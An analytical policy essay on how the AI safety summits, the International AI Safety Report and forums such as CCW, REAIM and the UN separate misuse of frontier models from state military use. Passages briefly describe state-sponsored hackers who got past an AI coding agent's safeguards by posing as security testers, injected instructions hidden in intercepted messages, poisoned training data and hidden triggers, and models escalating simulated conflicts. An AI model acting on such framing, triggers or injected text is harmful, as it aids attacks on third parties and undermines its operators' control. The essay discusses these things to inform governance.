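# Where the AI Safety Summits Drew the Line Between Misuse of Frontier Models and Military Use by States

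## What the summits covered and what they left out

Governments, AI companies, researchers and civil society groups meet at the international AI summits to discuss how to govern artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom held the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Later summits took place in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Switzerland will host the fifth in Geneva in June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates is to host in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). About 150 people attended the Bletchley summit, while *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) gives a recorded attendance of 600,000 for New Delhi. The same paper traces a shift in the official theme from "safety" to "action" to "impact".

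The early summits gave close attention to the danger that a powerful model might help someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack, but almost none to governments using the same models in their own armed forces. No summit text before Paris states this division as a rule, so we have to infer it from a close reading of the wording.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. General-purpose AI can perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide variety of tasks, while narrow AI is trained for one specific task or a few very similar ones. Misuse is the deliberate use of a model to cause harm, such as an attack with a pathogen or malicious code. State military use is the use of AI by a government's armed forces or defence agencies, for example in planning, intelligence, targeting or cyber operations. A non-state actor is a person or group not acting for a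 government, such as a criminal gang or a terrorist group. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004, which concerns weapons of mass destruction, defines a non-state actor as one "not acting under the lawful authority of any State".

### The agendas from Bletchley Park to Geneva

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a guidance paper from the weeks before the first meeting, set out two categories of risk for discussion. One was loss of control, meaning advanced systems that depart from human values and intentions. The other was misuse, such as "a bad actor" getting help from new AI capabilities in biological or cyber attacks, in developing dangerous technologies or in interfering with critical systems. One stated purpose of the talks was to "combat misuse of models by non-state actors".

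Under the same paper's plan, the summit would leave misinformation, bias and discrimination, and the mass automation of work to existing international and domestic processes, to avoid duplicating them. Military use is not on this list or on the list of topics the summit would cover, and officials gave no reason for leaving it out.

The text that governments agreed at the meeting is looser. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union recognised that substantial risks may come from "potential intentional misuse" of frontier models. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The Declaration does not use the phrase "non-state actors", and taken literally it would cover misuse by a defence ministry as well as by a gang. But it does not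 mention armed forces, weapons or war, and it is hard to believe that so many governments meant to put their own militaries under review without mentioning them.

The roundtable on misuse, chaired by Canada's industry minister François-Philippe Champagne, kept closer to the British plan. According to the summary in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), participants thought that GPT-4 and equivalent systems made it slightly easier for "less sophisticated bad actors" to carry out attacks, including cyberattacks and the design of biological or chemical weapons. That description fits a small group far better than a state with its own laboratories, and nothing in the summary concerns armed forces.

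The one exception is the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), which lists the use of AI for military purposes as a further risk but adds that it was "not the main subject of discussion on either day". It also records that Britain and other countries welcomed REAIM, the separate summit series on Responsible AI in the Military Domain that had begun that February. The hosts' plans for the meeting had not mentioned military use, and the summary covers it in two sentences.

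Seoul produced the most explicit wording of the series. In their statement, reproduced in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the ministers identified severe risk in a model's ability to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. In the next sentence they affirmed the importance of acting consistently with the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention and Resolution 1540, "in accordance with each state's obligations". Cyber attacks, which were prominent at Bletchley, do not appear. Elsewhere in the statement the ministers accepted a role in managing the risks of "commercially or publicly available" frontier models. That phrase would exclude a system that a defence ministry built for itself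 and never released.

Twenty-seven countries and the EU signed. China took part in the Seoul meeting but is missing from the list of signatories in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Officials also used the key term loosely in that press release. Its opening paragraphs describe models helping "malicious actors" to acquire chemical or biological weapons, a phrase that could include governments. The wording the ministers agreed, which covers only non-state actors, appears only in the notes at the end.

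By the Paris summit, the organisers had moved away from catastrophic risk. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter of the SIPRI Yearbook on armaments and disarmament, describes a summit about the benefits of AI, its fair distribution and its sustainability. Sixty-two states, including China, signed the final statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. A footnote in that text, the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), finally puts the exclusion of military use in writing. It restricts the Statement to "civil applications and use of AI only" and attributes the restriction to "the approach of previous Summits". This fairly describes what the earlier summits did, though neither the Bletchley Declaration nor the Seoul texts contain any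 such limit. The footnote is also in tension with the body of the Statement, where the signatories call for reflection on respect for humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict.

While the main Paris summit met in the Grand Palais, the French armed forces ministry held separate "Military Talks" on AI at the École Militaire on the afternoon of 10 February. The invitation, the French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *AI Action Summit* (2025), listed sessions on AI on the battlefield, models that can run with little computing power and energy, and the risks of military AI, along with an exhibition by French manufacturers. The Paris Declaration on Maintaining Human Control in AI enabled Weapon Systems followed the next day. Sofia Romansky, an analyst who spoke at the talks, said 26 primarily European states supported it, in The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies' article *Looking back at the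 AI Action Summit with Sofia Romansky*.

An amendment that the left-wing party La France insoumise tabled in the Assemblée nationale describes that declaration as a commitment by France and about thirty other countries never to use lethal autonomous weapon systems, which select and engage targets without human intervention once activated. Romansky thought that neither Paris document established concrete and immediate governance measures, but she credited the event with breaking the status quo by addressing military uses at all. Even as the amendment describes it, the declaration concerns who controls a weapon and leaves open what armies may do with a general-purpose model in planning, intelligence or cyber operations.

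Britain refused to sign the main Statement. A government spokesperson told reporters that the text did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security", according to the Kenyan newspaper The Standard. The phrase is too vague to show that Britain was objecting to the omission of military use. It could as easily refer to terrorists using pathogens as to armies using AI models, and Britain had left the military out of its own agenda in 2023.

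The New Delhi summit did little on either misuse or military use, so the summits as a whole can no longer be described as addressing misuse and neglecting military use. The New Delhi declaration did not mention frontier AI or its risks, according to *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. In Seoul, AI companies had promised to define intolerable risks and to hold back models that posed them, but their new voluntary commitments in New Delhi concerned anonymised data on how people use AI and tests in more languages. Nothing in IAPS's account of the New Delhi outcomes concerns armed forces.

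The published plans for Geneva continue in that direction. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and names two priorities: prosperity and progress for all, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. Neither misuse nor military use appears. The Swiss government had heard the case for including military use. Two of its ambassadors helped moderate a roundtable on 1 April 2026 at which participants raised military AI and autonomous weapons as an area where Geneva has particular relevance. The organisers' report, GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace Foundation's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026), draws on that discussion and 52 substantive written submissions. It identifies security, humanitarian law and human rights, "especially military use", as one of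 the two issue clusters that stood out most clearly, though it does not present this as a representative survey. The subject could still be added, because *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from the Swiss communications office BAKOM, says the framework is to remain "sufficiently open" to developments before the meeting on 21 and 22 June.

### A line drawn by who the user is

Together, the British guidance paper and the Seoul ministerial statement imply that the summits covered the use of models by private people or groups to cause mass harm, but not their use by a government's own forces. This is an inference, and the evidence for it is uneven. Two texts refer to non-state actors, the roundtable summary refers only to "bad actors", and the Bletchley Declaration does not say who the misuser would be.

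There is a respectable legal argument for focusing on non-state actors, because states have already agreed to ban biological and chemical weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents and toxins except for peaceful purposes such as making vaccines. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, and an international organisation inspects the parties' facilities. Resolution 1540 requires every state to outlaw the acquisition of such weapons by non-state actors. The law for states is therefore largely in place, and frontier AI changes how many private people might have the skill to make these weapons despite the law. The order of the sentences in the Seoul statement fits this reasoning, since the ministers placed the risk with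 non-state actors and then reminded states of their treaty duties, although they did not spell out the argument.

In practice, an AI developer can also restrict misuse by criminals more easily than military use by states. It can train a model to refuse to help with a nerve agent, and it can close the account of a criminal who keeps asking. But a government is a lawful customer, and its armed forces may use force in self-defence under the UN Charter. Its request for help with a military operation is therefore not evidence of wrongdoing in the way that a gang's request for ransomware is. To judge the request, the company would need to know the target and the likely harm to civilians, information an army has good reason to keep secret.

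The Bletchley roundtable's phrase about "less sophisticated" attackers also seems to support the rule, because someone without training gains the most from a patient expert adviser, while a state that wants a pathogen can hire microbiologists.

Historically, however, states have run by far the largest weapons programmes. The Soviet Union was one of the three depositary governments of the Biological Weapons Convention, then ran a secret biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Iraq killed thousands of Iranians and Kurds with chemical weapons in the 1980s. In the best-known non-state attack, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed just over a dozen people. Its attempts at biological weapons failed. AI could improve the next such group's chances, but a government that breaks its treaty commitments can use a model too,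 and the biological convention has no inspectorate to catch it. A secret state programme that used a commercial model to overcome a technical obstacle would fall outside the Seoul definition of severe risk, even though the result would be the kind of weapon the ministers feared.

The legal argument for focusing on non-state actors hardly applies to cyber operations. No treaty comparable to the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions forbids states to develop or use malicious code. UN members have endorsed voluntary norms, including one against damaging another country's critical infrastructure in peacetime, and the ordinary law of armed conflict applies in war. Most states practise espionage, and international law does not generally prohibit it. The UN convention on cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in 2024, deals with crime. Cyber was one of the two fields that most worried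 the Bletchley signatories, but it has no settled ban on states that would leave non-state actors as the remaining gap. Drawing the line by who the user is makes reasonable sense for pathogens and nerve agents, where treaties support it, but in cyber it rests mainly on each government's assumption that it is a legitimate user.

### One software flaw and four users

Suppose a frontier model finds an unreported flaw in widely used server software and writes working code to exploit it. Regardless of who asked for the code, it lets anyone who has it read and alter files on any machine that runs the software.

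A criminal using a frontier model to lock a hospital's files and demand a ransom is the kind of misuse the British guidance paper described, a cyber attack by a non-state bad actor. The Bletchley Declaration also covers it. The weapons the Seoul ministers named were chemical and biological, so they covered such an attack only through general language about foreseeable misuse.

If a hostile state's hackers used the same code to steal documents from a foreign ministry, the victim would consider them bad actors. They fit the British paper's warning that powerful models could reach "those who might wish us harm", but they are not "non-state actors". Whether the summit texts cover this case therefore depends on which phrase is applied, and readers may differ on whether the state is hostile.

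In November 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published an account of an espionage campaign by a group that it judged to be state-sponsored. The group had used the company's coding agent, a version of Claude that can write and run software with little supervision, to attack a range of organisations. It got past the model's safeguards partly by presenting the work as legitimate security testing. Anthropic treated this as misuse and banned the accounts, just as it would have if the hackers had been criminals with no state backing. The episode also shows that any rule based on who the user is will be hard to apply, because Anthropic had to work out who the hackers were after they had begun, and at the moment of each request it had only their own description to go on.

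The line is harder to draw when a government's own intelligence agency uses a software flaw to read a foreign weapons smuggler's messages, with a warrant and under domestic law. None of the summit texts addresses this case, and few of the governments that signed them would call it misuse. But the agency has to keep the flaw secret for the operation to work, which leaves hospitals and banks that run the software exposed. In 2017 a group published an exploit for Microsoft Windows that the US National Security Agency had reportedly developed and kept for its own use. Within weeks it was used in WannaCry, an attack that disrupted British hospitals and that the British and American governments blamed on North Korea. WannaCry did not involve AI, but it shows how a lawful user's tool can reach the people the summit participants worried about.

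In the last case, an army at war uses the code to shut down an enemy radar station. This may well be lawful, though using the same code against a civilian hospital would ordinarily be a war crime. The footnote to the Paris Statement excludes both operations from the Statement's scope, and the earlier texts contain nothing about either. At Seoul, ministers undertook to manage the risks of "commercially or publicly available" models, which covers a model the army rents from a company but not one it built itself. An evaluator could test the rented model before release to see whether it can find flaws of this kind, and the result would apply to the army as much as to the criminal. But the ministers made no provision for what the army does with the model.

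## How the International AI Safety Report separated general-purpose AI from military AI

The governments that met at Bletchley Park also commissioned a scientific review of advanced AI, now called the International AI Safety Report. The Report left out military use too, but it did so based on the type of AI. It covers general-purpose AI, and its first two editions treated military applications as a matter of narrow AI.

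Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report, which is meant to inform policymakers. The interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), had 75 contributing experts and came out in time for the Seoul summit. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), had 96 experts and came out in January 2025, before the Paris summit. The second full edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) had more than 100 and came out in February 2026, before the New Delhi summit.

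The Report recommends no policies, and its writers have full discretion over its content. But an advisory panel nominated by 30 governments, the EU and the UN comments on the drafts. In his foreword to the interim edition, Bengio thanked the panel for "initially shaping the report's scope", so governments' nominees had some influence over what the Report covers. He did not describe any advice they gave on military use.

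### The scope statement and its revisions

The introduction to the January 2025 edition contrasts general-purpose AI with narrow AI, whose risks the Report does not assess. It lists some harms that narrow AI can cause, such as biased hiring decisions and car crashes. "Narrow AI is also used in various military applications", Bengio and the other contributors wrote, giving lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) as their only example. "Such topics are covered in other fora and are outside the scope" of the Report, they added, without naming the forums.

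Read literally, this excludes less than it seems to. Armies can use general-purpose AI as well as narrow AI, and a general-purpose model in a military headquarters would still be within scope. LAWS are also an awkward example of narrow AI, because the term applies whatever kind of AI selects the targets. The 2026 edition counts some robotics and navigation systems as general-purpose AI, so a weapon could in principle use such a system.

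The 2025 edition has a second exclusion, in the chapter on biological and chemical attacks, which puts military applications of navigation systems, nanotechnology, autonomous robots and drones "beyond the scope of this report". This exclusion depends on what the technology is used for, regardless of whether the AI is general-purpose or narrow. Yet the same paragraph mentions the danger of letting AI systems decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, which is clearly a military use by a state.

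The interim edition described lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) as "a very small subset of the application of AI to militaries". The January 2025 edition dropped that phrase, leaving LAWS to stand for military AI in general. The interim edition also gave three reasons for concentrating on general-purpose AI: it had progressed fastest, its risks were less well understood, and the writers had little time. The later edition kept only the first two.

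The earlier editions excluded military use, but the opening note on scope in the 2026 edition does not mention it. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the focus to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. A footnote names bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright among the subjects they had dropped since 2025, but does not list military use. The 2026 edition has no chapter on military use, and its chapters on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical risks do not discuss what armed forces do with these models.

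### States as attackers

The Report does cover some conduct by states. In its 2025 chapter on cyber offence, the Report describes state-sponsored groups that had used general-purpose AI to translate technical papers, research satellite communication protocols and develop ways of evading detection, and warns that state actors could use more advanced capabilities against critical national infrastructure. One of its examples of what malicious code can do is Stuxnet, which damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. Stuxnet did not involve AI, and most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel.

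By 2026, Bengio and colleagues had found strong evidence that both criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers were using AI in their operations. They cited the espionage campaign that Anthropic had reported in November 2025, in which the attackers automated 80–90% of the work and people stepped in only for critical decisions. On this point the Report is broader than the Seoul ministers' statement, which concerned non-state actors.

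But states appear in these chapters as attackers, or as defenders whose work regulation might hamper. The 2025 edition warns that restricting offensive cyber research could weaken national security strategies, especially if other countries did not do the same. It does not discuss the risks that follow when a government uses the results of such research in its own military operations.

The chapters on biological and chemical weapons focus on how much AI helps novices and experts make them. State programmes appear mainly as historical examples, such as several that failed at mass production or at dispersing the agent. The International AI Safety Report notes in both full editions that important evidence is classified, and the 2026 edition adds that this is particularly true of evidence about state actors' use of AI.

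### A language model fine-tuned for targeting

Suppose an army licenses a large language model and trains it further on several years of its own intelligence reports. The model ranks incoming reports by how likely they are to identify a target. Analysts work from the list, and officers decide what to strike.

The original model is general-purpose AI. Further training on a smaller set of data is called fine-tuning. Under the January 2025 definition, a model adapted to "a narrower set of tasks" still counts as general-purpose, as does any system based on it. The interim edition's definition also included systems based on specialised models derived from general-purpose ones. The 2026 edition gives the example of a general-purpose model fine-tuned on radiological images. The army also fine-tuned a general-purpose model, using different data.

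By contrast, a program built from scratch to recognise tanks in drone footage, and able to do nothing else, is narrow AI. Both programs might contribute to the same air strike, but the exclusion as worded covers only the tank detector.

The Report covers a wider range of AI tools in biology. Bengio and the other contributors classed AlphaFold 2, which its makers designed only to predict protein structures, as general-purpose because other scientists had adapted it to further tasks. They also discussed specialised tools, such as one for predicting which variants of a virus will spread, because these could help someone design a weapon. Since the Report includes narrow tools that could aid a biological attack, the distinction between general-purpose and narrow AI cannot by itself explain why it leaves out a language model for targeting.

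Much of the science in the Report would be useful to the army in this example. The Report described models that invent facts and models that fail on unfamiliar inputs. An invented fact might connect the wrong person to an address, and a model might fail when the enemy changes its tactics. The Report also described attacks in which someone takes control of an AI system by hiding instructions in outside text. An enemy who expects the army to intercept its messages could hide instructions in them. An officer is also a weaker safeguard than the arrangement suggests. The Report cited a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

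If an army used a general-purpose model for targeting and the model's error led to a strike on the wrong house, the Report would class this as a malfunction, one of its three main categories of risk. It would not be malicious use, because the army wants the model to work properly. The chapter on reliability draws its examples largely from medicine, law and software, but it could include one from targeting without changing the definition of general-purpose AI.

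### Contracts, operations and the Anthropic dispute

The example is close to what armed forces have been buying. In the summer of 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for work on national security uses of AI. That December it opened GenAI.mil, a platform whose first model was Google's Gemini, to a workforce of about three million. In February 2026 American newspapers reported that US forces had used Anthropic's Claude in the January operation that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. The reports did not make clear what the model had done, which could have been anything from summarising documents to helping plan the raid.

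By then Anthropic and the department were disputing the terms of use. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but the company refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Donald Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label usually associated with firms linked to foreign adversaries. OpenAI announced an agreement with the department the same day.

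Anthropic sued in March, and a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a separate law, so the company remained shut out of defence contracts while the litigation continued.

Anthropic argued, among other things, that today's frontier models are not reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons. Both sides were therefore discussing LAWS as a possible use of a general-purpose model, a possibility that the 2025 scope statement obscures by putting LAWS under narrow AI. The 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025, so it could not have covered the dispute, although the contracts were public by then.

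### The argument that the focus on CBRN hides targeting

Well before these events, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker argued in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that policymakers were worrying about the wrong military risks. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, and Meredith Whittaker works at the messaging service Signal. They wrote mainly about American policy, but their argument applies equally to the Report.

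They first argued that the attention given to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons had hidden the ways armed forces already use AI, above all for intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR), the work of finding and tracking targets. They also argued that this focus had produced rules that did not cover these uses. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Almost no existing model had reached the threshold, and an army could fine-tune a much smaller one for targeting without having to report anything.

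Companies train commercial models on text and images from the internet, including a great deal of information about private people. This information is useful for surveillance and for compiling lists of targets, and attackers can extract some of it from a finished model by querying it. Because no method reliably removes personal data from a model after training, Khlaaf and colleagues concluded that restricting the export of the data or the model would not stop adversaries from exploiting the personal data.

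Finally, they argued that commercial models give an enemy new ways to attack the armed forces that use them. Someone could plant corrupted examples on websites where developers are likely to collect training data, or hide a trigger in a model that changes its behaviour later. The many people who label data and rate answers during training could also tamper with the model. Military engineers normally keep a record of where every component came from, which is impossible for a model trained on much of the web. They suggested that armed forces may need to keep military systems entirely separate from commercial models.

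The first step is largely convincing as a criticism of compute thresholds, but the evidence about general-purpose models was thin in 2024. The paper's main examples of harm are Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, systems that the Israeli military has used in Gaza. The paper acknowledges that none of them is a foundation model, its term for general-purpose AI. Its evidence about general-purpose models came mostly from sales pitches, such as a proposal to use OpenAI's image generator to help the Pentagon's computers recognise battlefield conditions. The paper calls the danger from CBRN weapons hypothetical, but much of its own case about general-purpose models was also hypothetical at the time. The contracts and reported operations since then have strengthened that case.

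The argument about personal data is the weakest, because recovering fragments of training data from a model falls far short of producing a usable list of targets, and an intelligence service can buy or intercept fresher information. The security argument has held up best. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues described much the same attacks, including corrupted data and hidden triggers, and judged them particularly serious where AI systems are used in sensitive work.

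Civilian AI can also reach armed forces without a contract. *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025), a study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the UN disarmament office, found that the open release of highly capable general-purpose models could affect how countries compete in military technology. Any defence ministry can download such a model and adapt it in private, and the developer cannot cut off access by closing an account.

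The study also defines misuse in a way that includes states, as the deliberate use of a technology in a way that its creators did not intend and would find undesirable or harmful. Under that definition, an army that fine-tuned an open model for targeting would be misusing it if it acted against the developer's wishes, but not if it had a contract for that purpose. Boulanin and colleagues did not apply the definition to such cases, but it implies that whether a military use counts as misuse can depend on the terms a company sets. Anthropic and the Pentagon were fighting over such terms.

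### Secrecy and the size of the task

The Report's omission of military AI can reasonably be defended. A scientific review has to rest on evidence that other scientists can check, and armies rarely publish how a model performed in an operation. Without information about the targets, the errors or the decisions that followed, reviewers would have little to assess beyond press reports and company announcements.

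This defence is weak because the writers faced similar secrecy over biological weapons and still wrote that chapter. They used public tests and harmless laboratory tasks as substitutes, such as a study in which an OpenAI model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures, and they explained what remained unknown. Researchers could test a model for military work in a similar way, by giving it invented intelligence reports and counting its mistakes. Some have already run simulated conflicts, and Khlaaf and colleagues report that off-the-shelf models often escalated them. Such tests could show whether a model is too unreliable to use in a war, although they would not reveal what happened in a real one.

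A better reason for leaving out military use is the need to keep the Report to a manageable size. By 2026 the writers had dropped several large civilian subjects, and covering military use properly would require specialists in the law of war and in military operations. Politics may also be a reason, since China, Israel and Ukraine all have nominees on the advisory panel, and it would be hard to write a chapter on targeting that experts from all three would accept as neutral. These are good reasons to leave the subject to someone else, and the writers could have given them openly. They apply to both general-purpose and narrow military AI.

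Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) led the group of experts that wrote *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. Yi Zeng was also China's nominee on the advisory panel for the first two editions of the International AI Safety Report. The review defines frontier AI to include specialised models and robots, so it could not have excluded military systems for being narrow. The review calls military applications "an important part of AI safety governance" but excludes them "in keeping with its research focus".

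That is clearer than the 2025 scope statement because it excludes military settings whatever type of AI is involved, but Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh don't explain why they chose a focus that leaves out something they consider important. The choice also limits their assessment of how prepared 24 countries are to govern frontier AI. Their 22 indicators include arrangements for testing models and reporting incidents, and a country could in principle do well on the indicators without any rules for how its army uses the same models.

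## Whether other forums deal with military AI

The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report left out military AI on the grounds that other forums cover it. Several do, but the talks closest to producing rules concern only autonomous weapons. The forums whose scope includes general-purpose models used for planning or intelligence have so far produced only voluntary principles and exchanges of views.

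### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a UN treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties, which include the United States, China and Russia, have discussed lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) for more than a decade, and a group of governmental experts has led the work since 2017. The parties decide by consensus, so any one party can block a decision. Other states and non-governmental organisations may attend the group's meetings but cannot vote, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026).

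In its early years the group agreed on principles, including that international humanitarian law applies to LAWS and that people cannot transfer accountability to machines. From 2024 it had the more concrete task of drafting the elements of an instrument, without deciding whether that instrument would be legally binding. It adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the result to a preparatory meeting the following week. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he listed a requirement of human control and judgement, measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and measures on responsibility. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at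 the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

At a review conference in Geneva, the treaty's parties agreed on 21 November 2026 to start "the elaboration of an international instrument" on LAWS over the next two years. The conference president, Julien Thoni, told reporters that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). The parties did not decide whether the instrument would be legally binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the conference had produced no clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

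So even for LAWS, the only military use the Safety Report named, the responsible forum had no agreed rules when the Report deferred to it, and it probably won't have any before late 2028.

### Whether a general-purpose model can be part of an autonomous weapon

The experts' report characterises a LAWS as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and lethally attack a target without its operator taking part. This wording does not depend on the type of AI, so it would cover a general-purpose model that chose targets for a drone and ordered the attack.

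The characterisation of LAWS depends on whether a person intervenes. The system described earlier, a language model that an army fine-tunes to rank its intelligence reports, is not a LAWS because officers decide what to strike. It would probably stay outside the characterisation even if the officers approved each strike after looking at the screen for a few seconds, so that the model's ranking in effect determined most of the choice.

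The boundary is less clear if the army connects the same model to a weapon that can attack without further approval. An earlier draft from the expert group, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), referred to a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and components, but the final text dropped that phrase. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari argued that the change could matter a great deal. A military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so under the old wording the station was not part of the weapon. Sari thought that under the new wording, sensors and analytical software might count as part of the weapon simply because they can contribute to an autonomous attack. The chair maintained that the new phrase means the same as the old one.

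If Sari's reading is right, the talks could cover a general-purpose model without anyone having planned it. States might then have to review the model under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires its parties to check whether a new weapon or method of warfare would be lawful to use. Sari was not sure that the drafters intended this.

The wording about loss of life, by contrast, narrows the characterisation. Bruun and colleagues report that most states wanted to drop the word "lethal" during the 2025 talks, because lethality depends on how an army uses a weapon. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping it. Under a compromise in the December draft, a system would still count if an army could also use it without killing anyone. The September characterisation puts loss of life in its main sentence. Model-written code that an army used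 to shut down an enemy radar station would fall outside it in any case, since the code itself kills nobody.

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) raises a different objection, that existing treaties and principles do not distinguish older autonomous weapons from those built on modern AI models. Many of these models began as civilian technology and may misclassify inputs in unfamiliar conditions. A definition that ignores the type of AI will last longer, which in den Bosch said the group wanted. The elements also require that people can understand a weapon's use and likely effects. This is sensible but hard to achieve with a large language model, because even its developers cannot fully explain its answers.

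### REAIM from The Hague to A Coruña

The Netherlands created the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) partly to widen discussion beyond lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The summits deal with military AI in general, so their scope includes language models that draft battle plans or sort intelligence. Any state may attend except Russia, which the organisers did not invite because of its invasion of Ukraine. Researchers and companies also take part.

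Each of the three REAIM summits has produced a voluntary document. More than 50 countries, including China and the United States, endorsed the "Call to Action" from The Hague in February 2023. More than 60, including the United States but not China, endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" from Seoul in September 2024. Eighty-five states attended the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, but neither China nor the United States endorsed its "Pathways to Action". *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, counted 40 endorsements as of 26 February, though published totals differ.

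The A Coruña document calls for national policies that guarantee human responsibility throughout an AI system's life, and for structured design and testing. An army that followed it would have to test its language model before relying on its output. But the document omits three of the five main recommendations from REAIM's own expert commission: a binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue, and a central network of experts. RSIS found the omissions unsurprising because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on their arsenals and governments are wary of paying for new institutions.

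REAIM will continue, as Kenya has offered to host a fourth summit in Nairobi in April 2027. The United States led a parallel effort, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The State Department issued the text a week after Bletchley, and many like-minded governments supported it, but Just Security reports that the United States has since suspended its work on the declaration.

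### Military and civilian tracks at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly was late to take up military AI as a whole. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, writes in *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* that until recently multilateral discussion covered only lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), "an important yet narrow field of application". That account is hard to reconcile with the idea that other forums were already dealing with the wider subject.

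In December 2024 the Assembly adopted Resolution 79/239, which asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views on military AI in areas other than LAWS. His report came out in June 2025. States described uses such as intelligence and surveillance, support for command decisions, cyber defence, logistics and training, all of which a general-purpose model might perform. Many contributors thought the risks were greatest where AI supports decisions to use force. But only 31 member states sent their views, compared with 73 for a similar exercise on LAWS the year before. Bruun and colleagues infer that governments have more developed positions on autonomous weapons than on the rest of military AI.

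In December 2025 the Assembly adopted resolution 80/58 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against. Its practical result was three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026. The United States stayed away, having argued that UN decisions about the future of AI would violate national sovereignty. Russia attended despite its vote. China, which had voted in favour, supported a new UN process, as did most of the states present. Many of them wanted a working group open to all UN members.

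Russia proposed the UN Disarmament Commission instead. The Commission works by consensus, and the United States had already kept it from meeting formally that year by objecting to an agenda item on emerging technologies. Just Security described the proposal as perhaps mischievous.

In October 2026 the UN was launching an initiative on military uses of AI, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). The Safety Report had left the subject to others almost two years earlier.

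The UN's newest AI bodies will not deal with military AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly set the terms for a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments and other groups. The Panel is to write evidence-based reports on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, much as the Safety Report does. Bruun and colleagues state that both bodies are mandated to cover only non-military uses, and describe a clear separation within the UN between military and civilian AI.

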